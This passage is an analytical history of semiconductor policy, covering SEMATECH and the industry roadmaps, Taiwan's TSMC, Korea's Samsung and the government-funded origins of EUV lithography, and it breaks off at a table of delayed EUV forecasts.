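In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop asking for its annual federal subsidy. The subsidy ended in fiscal year 1996 according to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*, and in May 1997 according to Howell.

The members kept buying SEMATECH's services without a subsidy, and paid more than they had before. SEMATECH began working with foreign companies on machines for larger wafers in 1995, and in 1999 it reorganised as International SEMATECH, which had eight American and five foreign members in the early 2000s. Flamm and Wang see the members' continued spending without a subsidy as the best evidence that they valued the consortium.

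It is weaker evidence that the subsidy had been necessary. The companies might have founded the consortium without federal money, although they had never done anything like it. In the 1990s they were also deciding whether to continue an organisation that already had a building, a staff and a workable strategy. Founding it without a subsidy in 1987 would have been a much larger risk, and their first plan failed.

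### The roadmaps

A new process node needs many improvements at about the same time. Finer lines require a better lithography machine, a photoresist that can hold the pattern, more accurate masks, and instruments that can find smaller defects. If the lithography machine is ready in 1995 and the resist in 1997, the machine's maker may have to wait two years for sales. Each supplier therefore needs to know what the others expect to deliver and when.

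The technology roadmaps of the 1990s were more specific than Moore's law, which was too rough a timetable for a resist maker to work out what its product had to do in a given year. Chipmakers, suppliers and researchers met to work out the requirements for several future nodes. They then identified problems that had no known solution and could delay everything else, so that companies and laboratories would work on those first. These discussions might have alarmed antitrust authorities, but the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave research consortia some protection.

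A federal advisory committee began the roadmapping effort with a workshop called Microtech 2000, whose results appeared in 1992. The industry's trade association then organised a national roadmap with help from SEMATECH, publishing the first official edition in 1994 and another in 1997. After that, industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan produced the roadmaps together.

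Before the roadmaps, new nodes had arrived about every three years. In 1992 SEMATECH, under its second chief executive, William Spencer, adopted a plan to shorten the gap to two. If each node doubles transistor density, density grows 16-fold in twelve years with a three-year gap and 64-fold with a two-year gap. (Transistors per chip had been growing faster, because chips were also getting larger.)

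The 1994 roadmap still assumed three years between nodes, but the 250-nanometre node arrived a year ahead of schedule. The 1997 edition kept the resulting two-year gap for the 180-nanometre node and later nodes.

### Did the roadmaps speed up scaling?

Prices also fell faster in the late 1990s. Flamm gives average annual changes in the price of chips, adjusted for improvements in quality:

| Product | 1991–95 | 1995–99 | 1991–99 |
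|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% | −52% |
| DRAM | −8% | −53% | −35% |
| Power transistors | −1% | −10% | −6% |
| Diodes and other single devices | +4% | −9% | −3% |

These figures make the acceleration look larger than it was. DRAM was unusually expensive in 1995 because of a shortage, and its price collapsed the next year when new factories opened. The table also shows a change of about 10 percentage points for power transistors, which do not depend much on printing finer lines. Weak demand in the late 1990s probably pushed down prices across the whole industry.

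Flamm estimates that the shorter gap between nodes accounted for a fairly modest 8 to 17 percent of the fall in microprocessors' quality-adjusted price in the late 1990s. He attributes about half of the fall to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the shorter gap. The other half includes the effects of better designs and any reduction in profit margins as competition increased. On those figures, prices would have fallen by 55 to 59 percent a year without the faster nodes, instead of 62 percent.

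This leaves out some benefits, since smaller transistors can also run faster. But most of the improvement in microprocessors during the 1990s would have happened even if a new node had arrived only every three years.

Flamm thinks coordination probably did change the pace. SEMATECH chose the two-year target before the industry achieved it, and suppliers could start development earlier because they knew what others were planning. Flamm had some stake in this conclusion because he had been one of the officials behind the policy of opening the consortium to foreign companies.

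The main difficulty is that competition could have produced the same result. Intel was racing to make faster processors, and memory makers in three countries were racing to make cheaper DRAM. Later roadmaps repeatedly forecast a return to a three-year cycle, but companies kept to two years. Flamm explains that a company gains nothing by slowing down if everyone else does too, and may lose a great deal if they do not. The roadmap was therefore only partly a timetable. Suppliers used it to decide what to prepare, but companies ignored it when they thought a rival might arrive first.

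Even so, the 1990s are the best case so far for a policy that changed the speed of scaling. Transistor density began doubling faster, as a consortium half funded by the government had intended, and there is a plausible account of how the consortium helped. The funding was also small by the industry's standards. If the roadmaps were responsible, though, most of the credit belongs to the exchange of information, which continued after the subsidy ended.

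### Did members spend more on research?

SEMATECH could have raised or lowered its members' research spending. Some research helps the whole industry so much that no single company wants to pay for it, and a consortium might commit its members to do more of it. A consortium might also let companies spend less by sharing work they would otherwise have repeated.

Irwin and Klenow tested this with data on 71 American semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993. Six had been SEMATECH members. The other members were mostly companies such as IBM, whose main business was not chips. Irwin and Klenow compared the companies' research spending as a share of sales, adjusting for age, the previous year's spending, lasting differences between companies, and conditions in each year.

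One study found that SEMATECH membership reduced companies' research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales. The six members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a reduction of 1.4 percent came to about $300 million a year. Research spending here includes the companies' dues to SEMATECH, so spending on their own research fell by even more. If the lost research was all duplication, SEMATECH saved more than the roughly $200 million a year it cost.

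That would have been a good use of money, but it would not have made scaling faster, because the companies would have learned the same things at lower cost. Irwin and Klenow also argue that such savings cannot justify a subsidy, because companies already have an incentive to pursue them. They looked for an effect on productivity too, but their margin of error was too large to draw a conclusion.

Flamm and Wang later obtained some of the original data and found serious mistakes. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. One estimate, a reduction of 1.04 percent, should have been about 0.01 percent. Another estimate, which gave larger companies more weight, remained at 1.53 percent. The sample was also a poor comparison group, because only 11 of the 71 companies made a broad range of integrated circuits, and 12 did not make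 semiconductors at all.

Flamm and Wang then removed the unsuitable companies, added new ones and extended the data to 1998. Most of their estimates still showed lower spending by members. However, the margins of error were very wide, and the size of the effect changed with the method. They found no clear effect on research by equipment suppliers, though SEMATECH was by then giving suppliers much of its money. The evidence leans towards a reduction in members' spending, but the $300 million figure is unreliable.

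They also disagreed about what a reduction would mean. Suppose two companies must each spend $60 million on preliminary work before a final project that costs $50 million and will earn $100 million. Neither will start, because the total cost is $110 million. If they share the preliminary work, each pays $30 million for it and $80 million in all, so both go ahead. Sharing then produces research that nobody would otherwise have done, and could speed up progress even if spending on other projects fell.

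### Other evaluations

Flamm and Wang describe a more direct approach by Link, Teece and Finan, who calculated the rate of return that member companies earned on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. This can show whether the dues were a good investment for the members, but it leaves out the benefits to everyone else, such as customers who paid less for chips. Link, Teece and Finan also did not try to measure how the consortium changed its members' own research.

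Irwin and Klenow cite a 1992 report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and efficiency, in return for about $17 million a year in contributions to SEMATECH. Intel presumably could not know how much it would have improved without the consortium.

John Horrigan studied share prices and found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the value of members that made both chips and computers, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but had little effect on members that only made chips. Competition may have forced chipmakers to pass their savings on to customers, which would explain the difference. Companies outside the consortium also seemed to gain a little, and such gains are a stronger argument for a subsidy than savings to members.

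In *Government as Network Catalyst*, Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues (2019) modelled how 451 organisations in the semiconductor industry chose alliance partners between 1987 and 1999. In many networks, newcomers prefer to connect with those who already have many connections. They propose that a government can speed up this process by linking a group of companies that others then want to join. The idea fits SEMATECH's later history, when foreign companies joined an originally American group. But a denser network of alliances would not by itself show that scaling went faster.

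### Why American companies recovered

By 1998, North American companies had 53 percent of world semiconductor revenue and Japanese companies had 26 percent. Howell credits government policy with a substantial part of this reversal, and quotes the chairman of NEC, who praised American cooperation between industry, government and universities. But the chairman was urging Japan to do the same, so he had a reason to emphasise that cooperation.

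The timing counts against SEMATECH as the main cause of the recovery. Irwin and Klenow found that the American industry's profits began to recover in 1988, when the consortium had barely started. SEMATECH did not turn to equipment suppliers until 1989, and new machines take years to develop and install. The dollar had fallen sharply against the yen since 1985, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and demand was recovering from the slump.

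The timing of the trade agreement fits the early recovery better, but the agreement helped mainly through DRAM prices, and most American companies had left the DRAM business. Better access to the Japanese market may have mattered more to them. Japan bought a large share of the world's chips, so raising the foreign share of its market from about 10 to 20 percent created a lot of new business, though not all of it went to American companies.

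American companies also moved to products with less competition. Thousands of programs ran only on Intel's microprocessors, so a computer maker could not easily replace an Intel microprocessor with a Japanese chip, as it could with DRAM. Microprocessors made up 29 percent of American semiconductor shipments by 1995, according to Flamm. Their value depended heavily on design, where American companies had kept their lead. DARPA's earlier support for university design research probably contributed to the shift, but demand for personal computers mattered more.

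Japan's problems explain much of the rest of the American recovery. Japan's economy slowed sharply after share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and its chipmakers depended on domestic sales and on DRAM. South Korean companies then began to take the DRAM market from them. Mowery, citing a study he wrote with Jeffrey Macher and David Hodges, attributes much of the improvement in American market shares to Japan's decline and to the growth of chipmaking in South Korea and Taiwan. The new producers took sales from Japanese chipmakers and bought many of their own machines from American suppliers.

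SEMATECH still deserves some credit for the recovery. It spent years helping American equipment makers improve their machines, which had to be good to sell in South Korea and Taiwan. Better yields also helped American chipmakers keep the customers they won. But so much changed at once that no study has been able to isolate SEMATECH's contribution, and the exchange rate, microprocessors and Japan's troubles would probably have produced a substantial recovery without it.

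Competition between American and Japanese companies had less effect on the pace of scaling than on who profited from it. The capacity of a DRAM chip quadrupled about every three years both in the 1970s, when American companies led the market, and in the 1980s, when Japanese companies did.

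## 1973–2010: how South Korea and Taiwan built leading chipmakers with state support

By 1996 South Korea had caught up with Japan in DRAM, with about 40 percent of the world market. By 2007 Taiwan had two thirds of the market for manufacturing chips designed by other companies. Both governments helped bring this about. Taiwan's government built the first factories itself and then turned them into companies, while South Korea's mostly helped private conglomerates borrow and paid for part of their research.

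### ITRI and the RCA licence

In the early 1970s Taiwan had foreign-owned plants that assembled and tested chips, and one small local maker of transistors. The National Research Council's *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013) traces Taiwan's chip policy to the oil crisis of 1973–74, which nearly stopped economic growth and made the government want industries that used less energy. Y. S. Sun, the economics minister, merged three laboratories in 1973 to form the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). He and Pan Wen-Yuan, an engineer at the American company RCA, decided that Taiwan would have to buy its chip technology.

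ITRI signed a licensing agreement with RCA on March 5, 1976, according to Taiwan Today. RCA's process printed lines about 7 microns wide, while the best American factories were at 3 microns, according to Business Next. But the process was thoroughly tested and made CMOS circuits, which use little power. CMOS then had about a tenth of the market and later became the standard for digital chips.

RCA trained 37 ITRI engineers in purchasing, quality control and cost accounting as well as production. The contract also covered mask-making, according to the Stockholm institute ISDP (2025), but one of the project's leaders recalled that RCA never taught it and that ITRI had to learn it from a Californian company. In 1977 ITRI opened a demonstration factory. RCA had guaranteed that at least 17 percent of the factory's chips would work, and 70 to 80 percent did. Robert Tsao, one of the trainees, credited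 new equipment and a staff that included engineers with Princeton doctorates, whose talents he thought were almost wasted on manufacturing.

Private companies still considered chips too risky, even with tax incentives and ITRI's technical help. So in 1980 the government created United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) and took 44 percent of the shares. ITRI gave UMC equipment and 31 staff, and found its first customer, a watchmaker.

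ITRI kept improving its process but fell further behind. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), Chang, who ran ITRI in the mid-1980s, estimated that RCA's technology was one generation behind the leaders when Taiwan licensed it, and that ITRI's was two and a half generations behind by 1987. Chip History puts the process that ITRI handed over that year at 2.5 to 3 microns. If each generation shrinks lines by 30 percent, Chang's estimate would put the leaders at about 1.0 to 1.2 microns, which is consistent with Intel being about to introduce a 1-micron microprocessor. Chang argued that a laboratory without a real commercial business could not keep up with companies that had one.

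### The founding of TSMC

Chang had run Texas Instruments' semiconductor business before Taiwan's premier recruited him to ITRI in 1985. Within weeks a minister, K. T. Li, gave him a few days to plan a new chip company. Chang thought Taiwan was weak in research, circuit design, marketing and patents, and might be good only at manufacturing. He therefore proposed what he called "the least evil choice", a foundry that would make only other companies' designs.

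The idea came partly from American research. Chang had read Carver Mead, whose design rules had separated chip design from manufacturing in universities, and thought the two might be separated in business too.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) opened in 1987. The government's Development Fund supplied 44 percent of its capital according to Howell, or 40 percent according to the National Research Council. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, was the only large company willing to invest. It supplied 27 to 28 percent, and local private investors supplied most of the rest.

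The state contributed more to TSMC than its share of the capital. TSMC started with NT$1.38 billion (roughly $40 million) in paid-in capital and leased a factory that ITRI had built. Tsao, who ran the rival UMC, recalled that the factory had cost $100 million, and that ITRI charged TSMC $2 million in rent while giving it $7 million in subsidies. Tsao had reason to resent this arrangement, but even if he exaggerated, the factory was probably worth more than TSMC's entire paid-in capital.

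Besides investing in TSMC, Philips licensed it a newer manufacturing process, bought some of its chips, and used its own agreements with other companies to protect TSMC from patent suits.

### How a foundry pays for the next factory

TSMC had few natural customers at first. Established chipmakers sent it work when their own factories were full and took it back when they had room. The few "fabless" companies, which design chips but have no factory, mostly used Japanese manufacturers because they did not yet trust TSMC or its technology. TSMC lost money in 1987 and 1990. Chang knew many designers who wanted to start companies but could not raise the money for a factory, and he hoped a foundry would let them do so without one. From 1991 the number of fabless companies grew quickly, and by 2007 they had revenues of $50 billion, according to the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris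 Chang* (2007).

Sharing a factory lets chip designers spread its cost over more wafers. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and can process 30,000 wafers a month for five years, or 1.8 million in all. If it is full, its construction cost comes to about $560 per wafer. A designer who built the same factory alone but needed only 1,500 wafers a month would have to recover about $11,000 from each one. A smaller factory would still need at least one of every expensive machine. Twenty such designers can fill a foundry and share the cost of developing its next process.

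Pooling orders from many designers also makes demand steadier. If each designer's orders vary independently by 30 percent, the total for twenty equal customers varies by about 7 percent. Pooling helps less in a general slump, when everyone orders fewer chips. But a foundry can switch from a product that sells badly to one that sells well, which a company committed to DRAM cannot easily do.

A foundry also learns from making all its customers' chips. Some early customers taught TSMC techniques it needed to make their designs, and their complaints helped it correct its process. By 1999 one Taiwanese foundry executive considered his company equal to Intel, with both at the 0.18-micron generation.

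The government no longer had to pay for the factories directly. Howell reports that in 2000 Taiwanese companies planned to build 30 factories by 2010 for about $60 billion, half from their profits and half from selling shares. Tax policy increased the money available from both sources. TSMC had built up so many tax credits in the late 1990s that its reported profits were higher after tax than before tax. Taiwan had also abolished its capital gains tax in 1990. Employees who received shares paid income tax only on the face value, even though the market price could be more than 50 times as high. This tax break let foundries offer engineers pay that foreign rivals could not match.

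### Samsung's years of losses

South Korea's government had long influenced which industries the banks lent to, and chips were among those it favoured. The chipmakers that borrowed belonged to conglomerates known as chaebol. One of these, the Samsung group, had sales of about $50 billion in the early 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*, and made goods ranging from consumer electronics to aircraft products.

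Samsung entered the DRAM business in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron. The price of a 64-kilobit chip then fell from $3.50 to $0.35. By the end of 1986, Samsung's chip business had lost more than $300 million, according to *FAB / VOL. II*, an unsigned online history. This was more than the business was worth on paper, so an independent company would probably have failed. The rest of the Samsung group covered the losses, and the memory business made its first profit in 1988, helped by the high prices that followed the US–Japan trade agreement.

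The same history gives dates for each generation of Samsung's chips:

| DRAM chip | Samsung's date | Gap behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 256 kilobits | October 1984 | about 3 years |
| 1 megabit | July 1986 | about 2 years |
| 4 megabits | February 1988 | about 1 year |
| 16 megabits | September 1990 | none |
| 64 megabits | 1992 | Samsung first |

Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle* credits Samsung with the first 64-megabit DRAM chip in 1992. Samsung then led the DRAM market for twenty years.

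### The joint research projects

In October 1986 the South Korean government began a joint project to develop a 4-megabit DRAM with 0.8-micron features. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory, ran the project with Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Joo (2019) writes in *The Case Study on Joint R&D of 4M DRAM Technology in Korea* that the companies had asked for the project because American and Japanese firms were guarding their technology closely. ETRI set separate targets for each company, scored the results, and held a progress meeting every morning. The companies therefore shared some of their work while competing to finish first. A second project, for 16- and 64-megabit chips, involved about 1,400 researchers and 19 universities and extended to materials and manufacturing equipment.

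ETRI (2015) credits this research with producing a 4-megabit chip slightly before the advanced countries did. That conflicts with the one-year gap in the table, and ETRI was judging its own project. Its dates also suggest that Samsung was ahead of the national effort. The 4-megabit project succeeded in February 1989 by ETRI's account, a year after Samsung's chip, and the 16-megabit project in March 1991, six months after Samsung's. Some of the difference may come from dating different stages of development. But Samsung had already cut its gap from three years to two before the first project began, and the gap kept shrinking at about the same rate afterwards. If the projects sped up any company's progress, they more likely helped Goldstar and Hyundai, which were further behind.

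Cheap credit could easily have been worth more than the government's research money. The Los Angeles Times reported that the government was paying more than half of a research budget of about $360 million for 1986 to 1993, or more than $26 million a year. Samsung alone expected to invest $1.3 billion in chip production in 1992, almost as much as its chip sales the year before. If a company borrowed $1 billion at three percentage points below the market rate, it would save $30 million a year in interest.

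State finance also kept a second large memory maker in business. Hyundai took over Goldstar's chip business in the late 1990s and was soon in serious financial trouble. In early 2001 the state-owned Korea Development Bank bought its bonds on generous terms, although South Korea had promised the International Monetary Fund that it would stop directing credit in this way. The company, later called Hynix, spent years looking for a buyer before the SK group took it over in 2012.

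### What part did security play?

Both countries faced neighbours that claimed their territory. South Korea built up heavy industry in the 1970s partly because American troops were withdrawing, and this enlarged the conglomerates that later made chips. But officials in both countries gave mainly economic reasons for entering the chip industry. Taiwan's premier, for example, told Chang that he wanted research turned into profits for industry. Neither country had a military programme that bought chips on the scale of Minuteman, and UMC started out making chips for watches.

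Taiwan's defence ministry assigned ITRI about 400 conscripts a year, mostly graduates of leading universities, who worked there as engineers for at least four years instead of doing ordinary military service. ITRI's pay was low, so it might have struggled to hire them without this arrangement.

Being on the American side of the Cold War probably mattered more. RCA could sell its technology to Taiwan, and Micron could sell its technology to South Korea. Both countries could buy machines that CoCom kept from the Soviet Union. They could also sell to American customers, without whom TSMC would have had few chip designers to serve. However, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that companies in the leading countries were growing reluctant to sell advanced technology to Asian rivals.

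American universities and companies had also trained many of the engineers. By 2001 about 4,300 Taiwanese engineers had returned from abroad to work in the Hsinchu science park, which the government had built next to ITRI. Chang filled TSMC's early management with people he knew from Texas Instruments. Koreans who had studied in the United States in the 1970s came home in the 1980s to lead chip development at Samsung and its rivals, according to the Korean Cultural Center (2026). Neither government could have trained such people quickly, but both gave them good reasons to return.

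### State creation or private risk?

Taiwan is better evidence than South Korea for the view that the state created the industry. Private investors had the chance to start a chip company and declined, and even in 1986 only one large foreign company would put money into TSMC. The government's planners had asked only for a chip company, and Chang chose what kind, so Howell gives them too much credit in calling the foundry model a direct consequence of their decisions. But TSMC would probably not have existed without government money.

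State backing did not guarantee success. In 1994 ITRI turned another of its projects into Vanguard, a DRAM maker, which gave up memory in the early 2000s and became a foundry. UMC, which like TSMC came out of ITRI, competed with TSMC at the leading edge for years but later moved to specialised chips, as AmCham Taiwan's *Inside Taiwan’s First Semiconductor Company* (2025) recounts. Singapore put public money into its own foundry, Chartered. Around 2005 an analyst calculated that TSMC had earned 110 percent of all the profits pure foundries had ever made, meaning that the others had together lost money.

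Private risk-taking explains more of the industry's success in South Korea than in Taiwan. Samsung chose DRAM, paid for three generations of chips before the joint research began, and took losses that could have ruined its chip business. But the group could afford those losses partly because the government had spent decades steering cheap loans to companies like it. Without that help, Samsung might still have entered the business, but it seems less likely that it would have kept investing so heavily through 1985 and 1986.

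South Korea and Taiwan subsidised chipmakers that also had to satisfy foreign buyers, which put them under pressure that state support alone could not create. This is probably the most important difference between their policies and those that failed. An American computer maker could buy its DRAM from Japan if Samsung's was worse, and a fabless company could take its designs to another foundry. Soviet factories had no such customers, and the national champions of Britain and France could rely on their governments to favour them.

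### Did this make scaling faster?

Samsung's dates allow a rough test of whether Korean competition sped up DRAM scaling. While the leaders took their usual three years to quadruple capacity, Samsung took about two because it was catching up. Its 64-megabit chip followed about two years later, which could mean that Samsung, by then the leader, was pushing the whole industry to move faster. But that is a single step, and ETRI elsewhere dates the chip to 1993. Korean competition affected prices more clearly, since three more companies were building factories and selling DRAM.

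The foundries could have slowed scaling. In the early 2000s the National Academies described them as "fast followers" that quickly adopted new manufacturing technology, and questioned whether they would spend enough on research as they took work from the companies that had developed that technology. The opposite argument is that, because factories were becoming too expensive for most chipmakers, fewer companies could have used each new node without foundries, leaving less money to develop the next one.

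That argument grew stronger as costs rose, but before 2010 Intel, IBM and the memory makers were also paying to develop their own new nodes, and Intel usually brought its new logic processes into production first. By 2010 the foundries had clearly changed who could use leading-edge manufacturing, because a company with a good design no longer needed a billion dollars for a factory.

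## 1985–2019: public research behind extreme ultraviolet lithography and the FinFET

Two of the most important inventions behind new chip nodes were extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which reached mass production in 2019, and the FinFET, a transistor shaped like a fin, which Intel adopted in 2011. American public money helped start both, and private companies then spent many years making them work in factories.

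### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine prints with light of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the wavelength used in the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A standard EUV machine's aperture is only about a quarter as large, which offsets part of the gain in resolution. By the resolution formula, the smallest feature shrinks by a factor of 3.5 (14.3/4.1), so a single exposure can fit roughly 12 times as many features into the same area.

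EUV light is difficult to make. According to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a history from a Georgetown University research centre, the machine shoots 50,000 droplets of tin a second into a vacuum, each about 30 micrometres across. A powerful carbon dioxide laser turns every droplet into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off a flash of EUV light, but it also throws out tin that can coat or erode the mirror next to it.

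Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors would also absorb most of it, so EUV machines use mirrors with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each pair about half a wavelength thick. Each boundary between layers reflects only a little light, but at that spacing the weak reflections reinforce each other. The best mirrors reflect a little over 70 percent of the light, according to NIST's *Next Generation Lithography* (2011). In that white paper, staff of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, SEMATECH and the light-source maker Cymer asked the government for research money.

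If light bounces off ten mirrors that each reflect 70 percent of it, 2.8 percent is left. If dirt lowers each mirror's reflectivity to 65 percent, only 1.3 percent is left, and the machine prints about half as fast.

The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern formed in a material that absorbs the light. A tiny bump under the reflecting layers can spoil the pattern even if the surface looks clean. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation*, the engineer Lennie Klebanoff compares keeping the mask clean to allowing nothing bigger than a basketball on an area the size of the continental United States.

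### Telescopes, fusion lasers and missile defence

The idea of focusing this kind of light, which physicists then called soft X-rays, came from work on telescopes and microscopes. Researchers ran some of the first imaging tests at a NASA centre in Alabama around 1981. Three years later Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began to think about using soft X-rays to print chips. When he presented his first results in 1986, his audience doubted that he had made an image.

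Bell Labs had no more success when it proposed similar work to the US government that year. The reviewers were "extremely negative" because they thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 microns, though chipmakers needed them within twenty years.

The government's weapons laboratories took up the idea anyway, because they already had the skills. Researchers from Lawrence Livermore's laser fusion programme followed Kinoshita's work and proposed a complete lithography system in 1988. Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background* credits Livermore with early work on the reflective coatings and Sandia with new ways of generating the light. Sandia and Bell Labs had demonstrated a system with a laser-plasma source by the early 1990s.

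Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, trace extreme ultraviolet lithography to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. Energy Secretary Federico Peña traced it to research on keeping nuclear weapons safe and reliable. Both could be right, since the same laboratories worked on powerful lasers for several military purposes. In 1962, military rivalry had helped by leading the Air Force to buy chips for Minuteman. This time it helped through the missile defence researchers, who had no particular need for denser chips but supplied lasers, coatings and trained people.

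Early public spending was modest. In 1993 the Department of Energy was spending about $9.3 million a year on Sandia's joint project with industry on soft X-ray lithography, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Contributions of DOE Weapons Labs and NIST to Semiconductor Technology* (1993). The following year the department began funding a national EUV programme at Livermore, Sandia, Berkeley and Bell Labs. DARPA's own lithography programme, which started in 1991, covered several rival methods.

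Companies were already heavily involved. Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992. Kinoshita later listed about 300 people who had made important contributions by 1996. By VerWey's count, about three quarters of them were in the United States. Roughly 60 percent of those listed worked in industry, 30 percent in government-supported laboratories and 10 percent in universities.

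### What happened when federal money stopped

Congress and the Clinton administration were cutting spending in the mid-1990s, and the weapons laboratories' work for industry was easy to cut. The Department of Energy's technology transfer budget had been $264 million, but the chairman of a House Committee on Science (1996) hearing said it had fallen in the two years since. Federal funding for EUV ended at about the same time. Intel paid to keep the researchers together while it looked for a longer-term arrangement.

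In March 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola signed an agreement with Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley through a new company, EUV LLC. Peña and Gordon Moore announced the deal that September. According to Intel's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997), Peña said the companies would pay $130 million over three years to cover the laboratories' costs and contribute another $120 million in materials, equipment and their own staff. Many accounts less precisely describe the total of $250 million as a payment to the laboratories.

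Sandia and Livermore would each get 45 percent of the money, about $19.5 million a year, and Berkeley would get 10 percent. The laboratories lost their federal funding for EUV but ended up with more money for the work. Sandia's share was twice what the Department of Energy had been contributing to its project in 1993.

That result supports the view that industry will pay for research it needs. Intel's profits depended on smaller transistors, and Moore thought ordinary optical methods would last only about two more generations. But the companies were paying to develop an idea that already had some evidence behind it. Moore said the national laboratories had established the "proof of concept" and shown that the light source and optics could work. Government reviewers had dismissed the idea in 1986, and chipmakers made no comparable offer then either.

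The companies were also hiring researchers and equipment that taxpayers had funded for decades. About 100 researchers worked full time on the project, and the directors of Sandia and Livermore expected most of them to come from existing staff. Berkeley tested the mirrors with its Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator that produces very bright EUV light. Assembling the same skills and equipment from scratch would have been expensive for a private laboratory.

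Gwyn and Wurm (2008) write in *EUV LLC* that without the company, American EUV research would have stopped in about 1997 and EUV would not have become a serious option for factories. Gwyn ran EUV LLC, so he had a reason to think it was indispensable. The first claim is believable, since federal funding had already ended. The second is harder to accept, because Japan and Europe set up EUV consortia with government support in 1998. Without the American programme, they might have taken longer or chosen a different method.

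Intel was also unusual in being able to pay for the research. If it had had a bad year in 1996, the research group might have broken up. The fact that one very profitable company stepped in is weak evidence that others would do the same whenever a government cuts research.

### The legal agreement

The legal instrument was a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 and extended them to the Department of Energy's contractor-run laboratories in 1989. Under a CRADA, a laboratory can give a company access to its staff and equipment and accept money from the company, but it cannot pay the company.

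The law lets the two sides negotiate who owns the resulting inventions. EUV LLC got exclusive rights to use them for EUV lithography, while rights to other uses went back to the laboratories. The government also kept a free licence for its own needs. This was a reasonable trade for the companies, which wanted better chips and had little use for a new sensor or mirror coating in other fields.

The three laboratories formed a "Virtual National Laboratory" so the companies could deal with a single organisation. Even so, negotiations took four months. Peña called the agreement complicated and challenging, and Richard Freeman, who negotiated it for the laboratories, said it would never have happened without good will on all sides.

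### The dispute over Nikon and ASML

EUV LLC's members made chips, so they needed another company to turn the research into machines they could buy. The obvious candidates were foreign. According to Schacht and McLoughlin, Nikon had 50 percent of the world market for steppers, Canon 29 percent and ASML 10 percent. All the American companies together had less than 10 percent.

The first question from reporters at the 1997 announcement was how the programme would avoid helping Japanese toolmakers. EUV LLC was then negotiating a licence with Nikon. Critics said the licence would give a dominant foreign company the results of research that American taxpayers had initially funded, and might drive the remaining American manufacturers out of business. Supporters replied that the chipmakers were now paying and should be free to choose the best supplier. They added that CRADA law required laboratories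 to prefer partners who would manufacture in the United States, but did not exclude foreign companies.

The government effectively kept the Japanese companies out. It let ASML join in 1999, after Intel pressed for this. In return, ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55 percent of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and share what it learned in the European programme. The German chipmaker Infineon also joined, despite objections from the Commerce Department.

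Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000), in *National Technology Policy in Global Markets*, considered the agreement better designed and managed than earlier CRADAs, but also an example of how hard it is to balance political and economic goals. The political aim was to help American equipment makers, but the companies paying for the research mainly wanted good machines soon, preferably from several suppliers.

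### The prototype

Around the time the agreement began, in 1997, a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. IBM had worked for years on X-ray lithography, in which the mask casts a shadow onto the wafer. No lens shrinks the image, so the features on the mask have to be as small as those on the chip, and such masks proved extremely hard to make.

In April 2001 the American laboratories completed a full-scale EUV prototype that weighed 10 tons and used light with a wavelength of 13.4 nanometres. By then the consortium also included Micron, Infineon and IBM, and the members extended the agreement from 2002 to 2005. Sandia Lab News' *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005* reports that the extension authorised up to $65 million more, for a total of up to $315 million. EUV LLC closed in 2004, and SEMATECH took over some of its work on masks and photoresists.

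The prototype showed that the parts could work together, but it was still far from a machine that could process thousands of wafers a day for years.

### Why the monopoly was Dutch

American lithography companies were in trouble well before EUV. SEMATECH and DARPA had failed to persuade chipmakers to buy American steppers, and by 2000 the Silicon Valley Group was the last major American supplier. Intel doubted that Silicon Valley Group could deliver an EUV machine and lobbied for ASML to buy the company. ASML completed the purchase in 2001, after a long national security review, gaining an important supplier to Intel and becoming the world's largest lithography company.

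The Japanese companies made poor bets. Canon spent heavily on X-ray lithography until 2001, and Nikon pursued electron-beam projection until 2005, alongside EUV. ASML also had an electron-beam venture, with the American company Applied Materials, but dropped it in early 2001 to concentrate on EUV. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009. Nikon followed in 2011, and by then developing a machine had become extremely expensive.

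Keeping Nikon and Canon out of EUV LLC may have hurt their EUV efforts. Gwyn later thought it had prevented strong competition among EUV suppliers. But the Japanese companies had a government-backed programme at home, and the Japanese and American consortia held some technical exchanges in 2001. Intel also bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep it working on EUV. Exclusion probably hurt Nikon less than its divided effort and the high cost of the machine did.

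ASML also relied on other companies, and reportedly makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine itself. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply the mirrors and the lasers respectively, and Cymer, in San Diego, developed the light source. The American programme therefore left the United States with important suppliers but no company that could assemble and sell the whole machine. ASML's resulting monopoly gave the Dutch government the power to block sales to China, which is now trying to build its own EUV machine.

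### Seventeen years late

Moore said in 1997 that chipmakers would need EUV in production by about 2002. Companies kept postponing it:

| When | Expectation |
|---|---|
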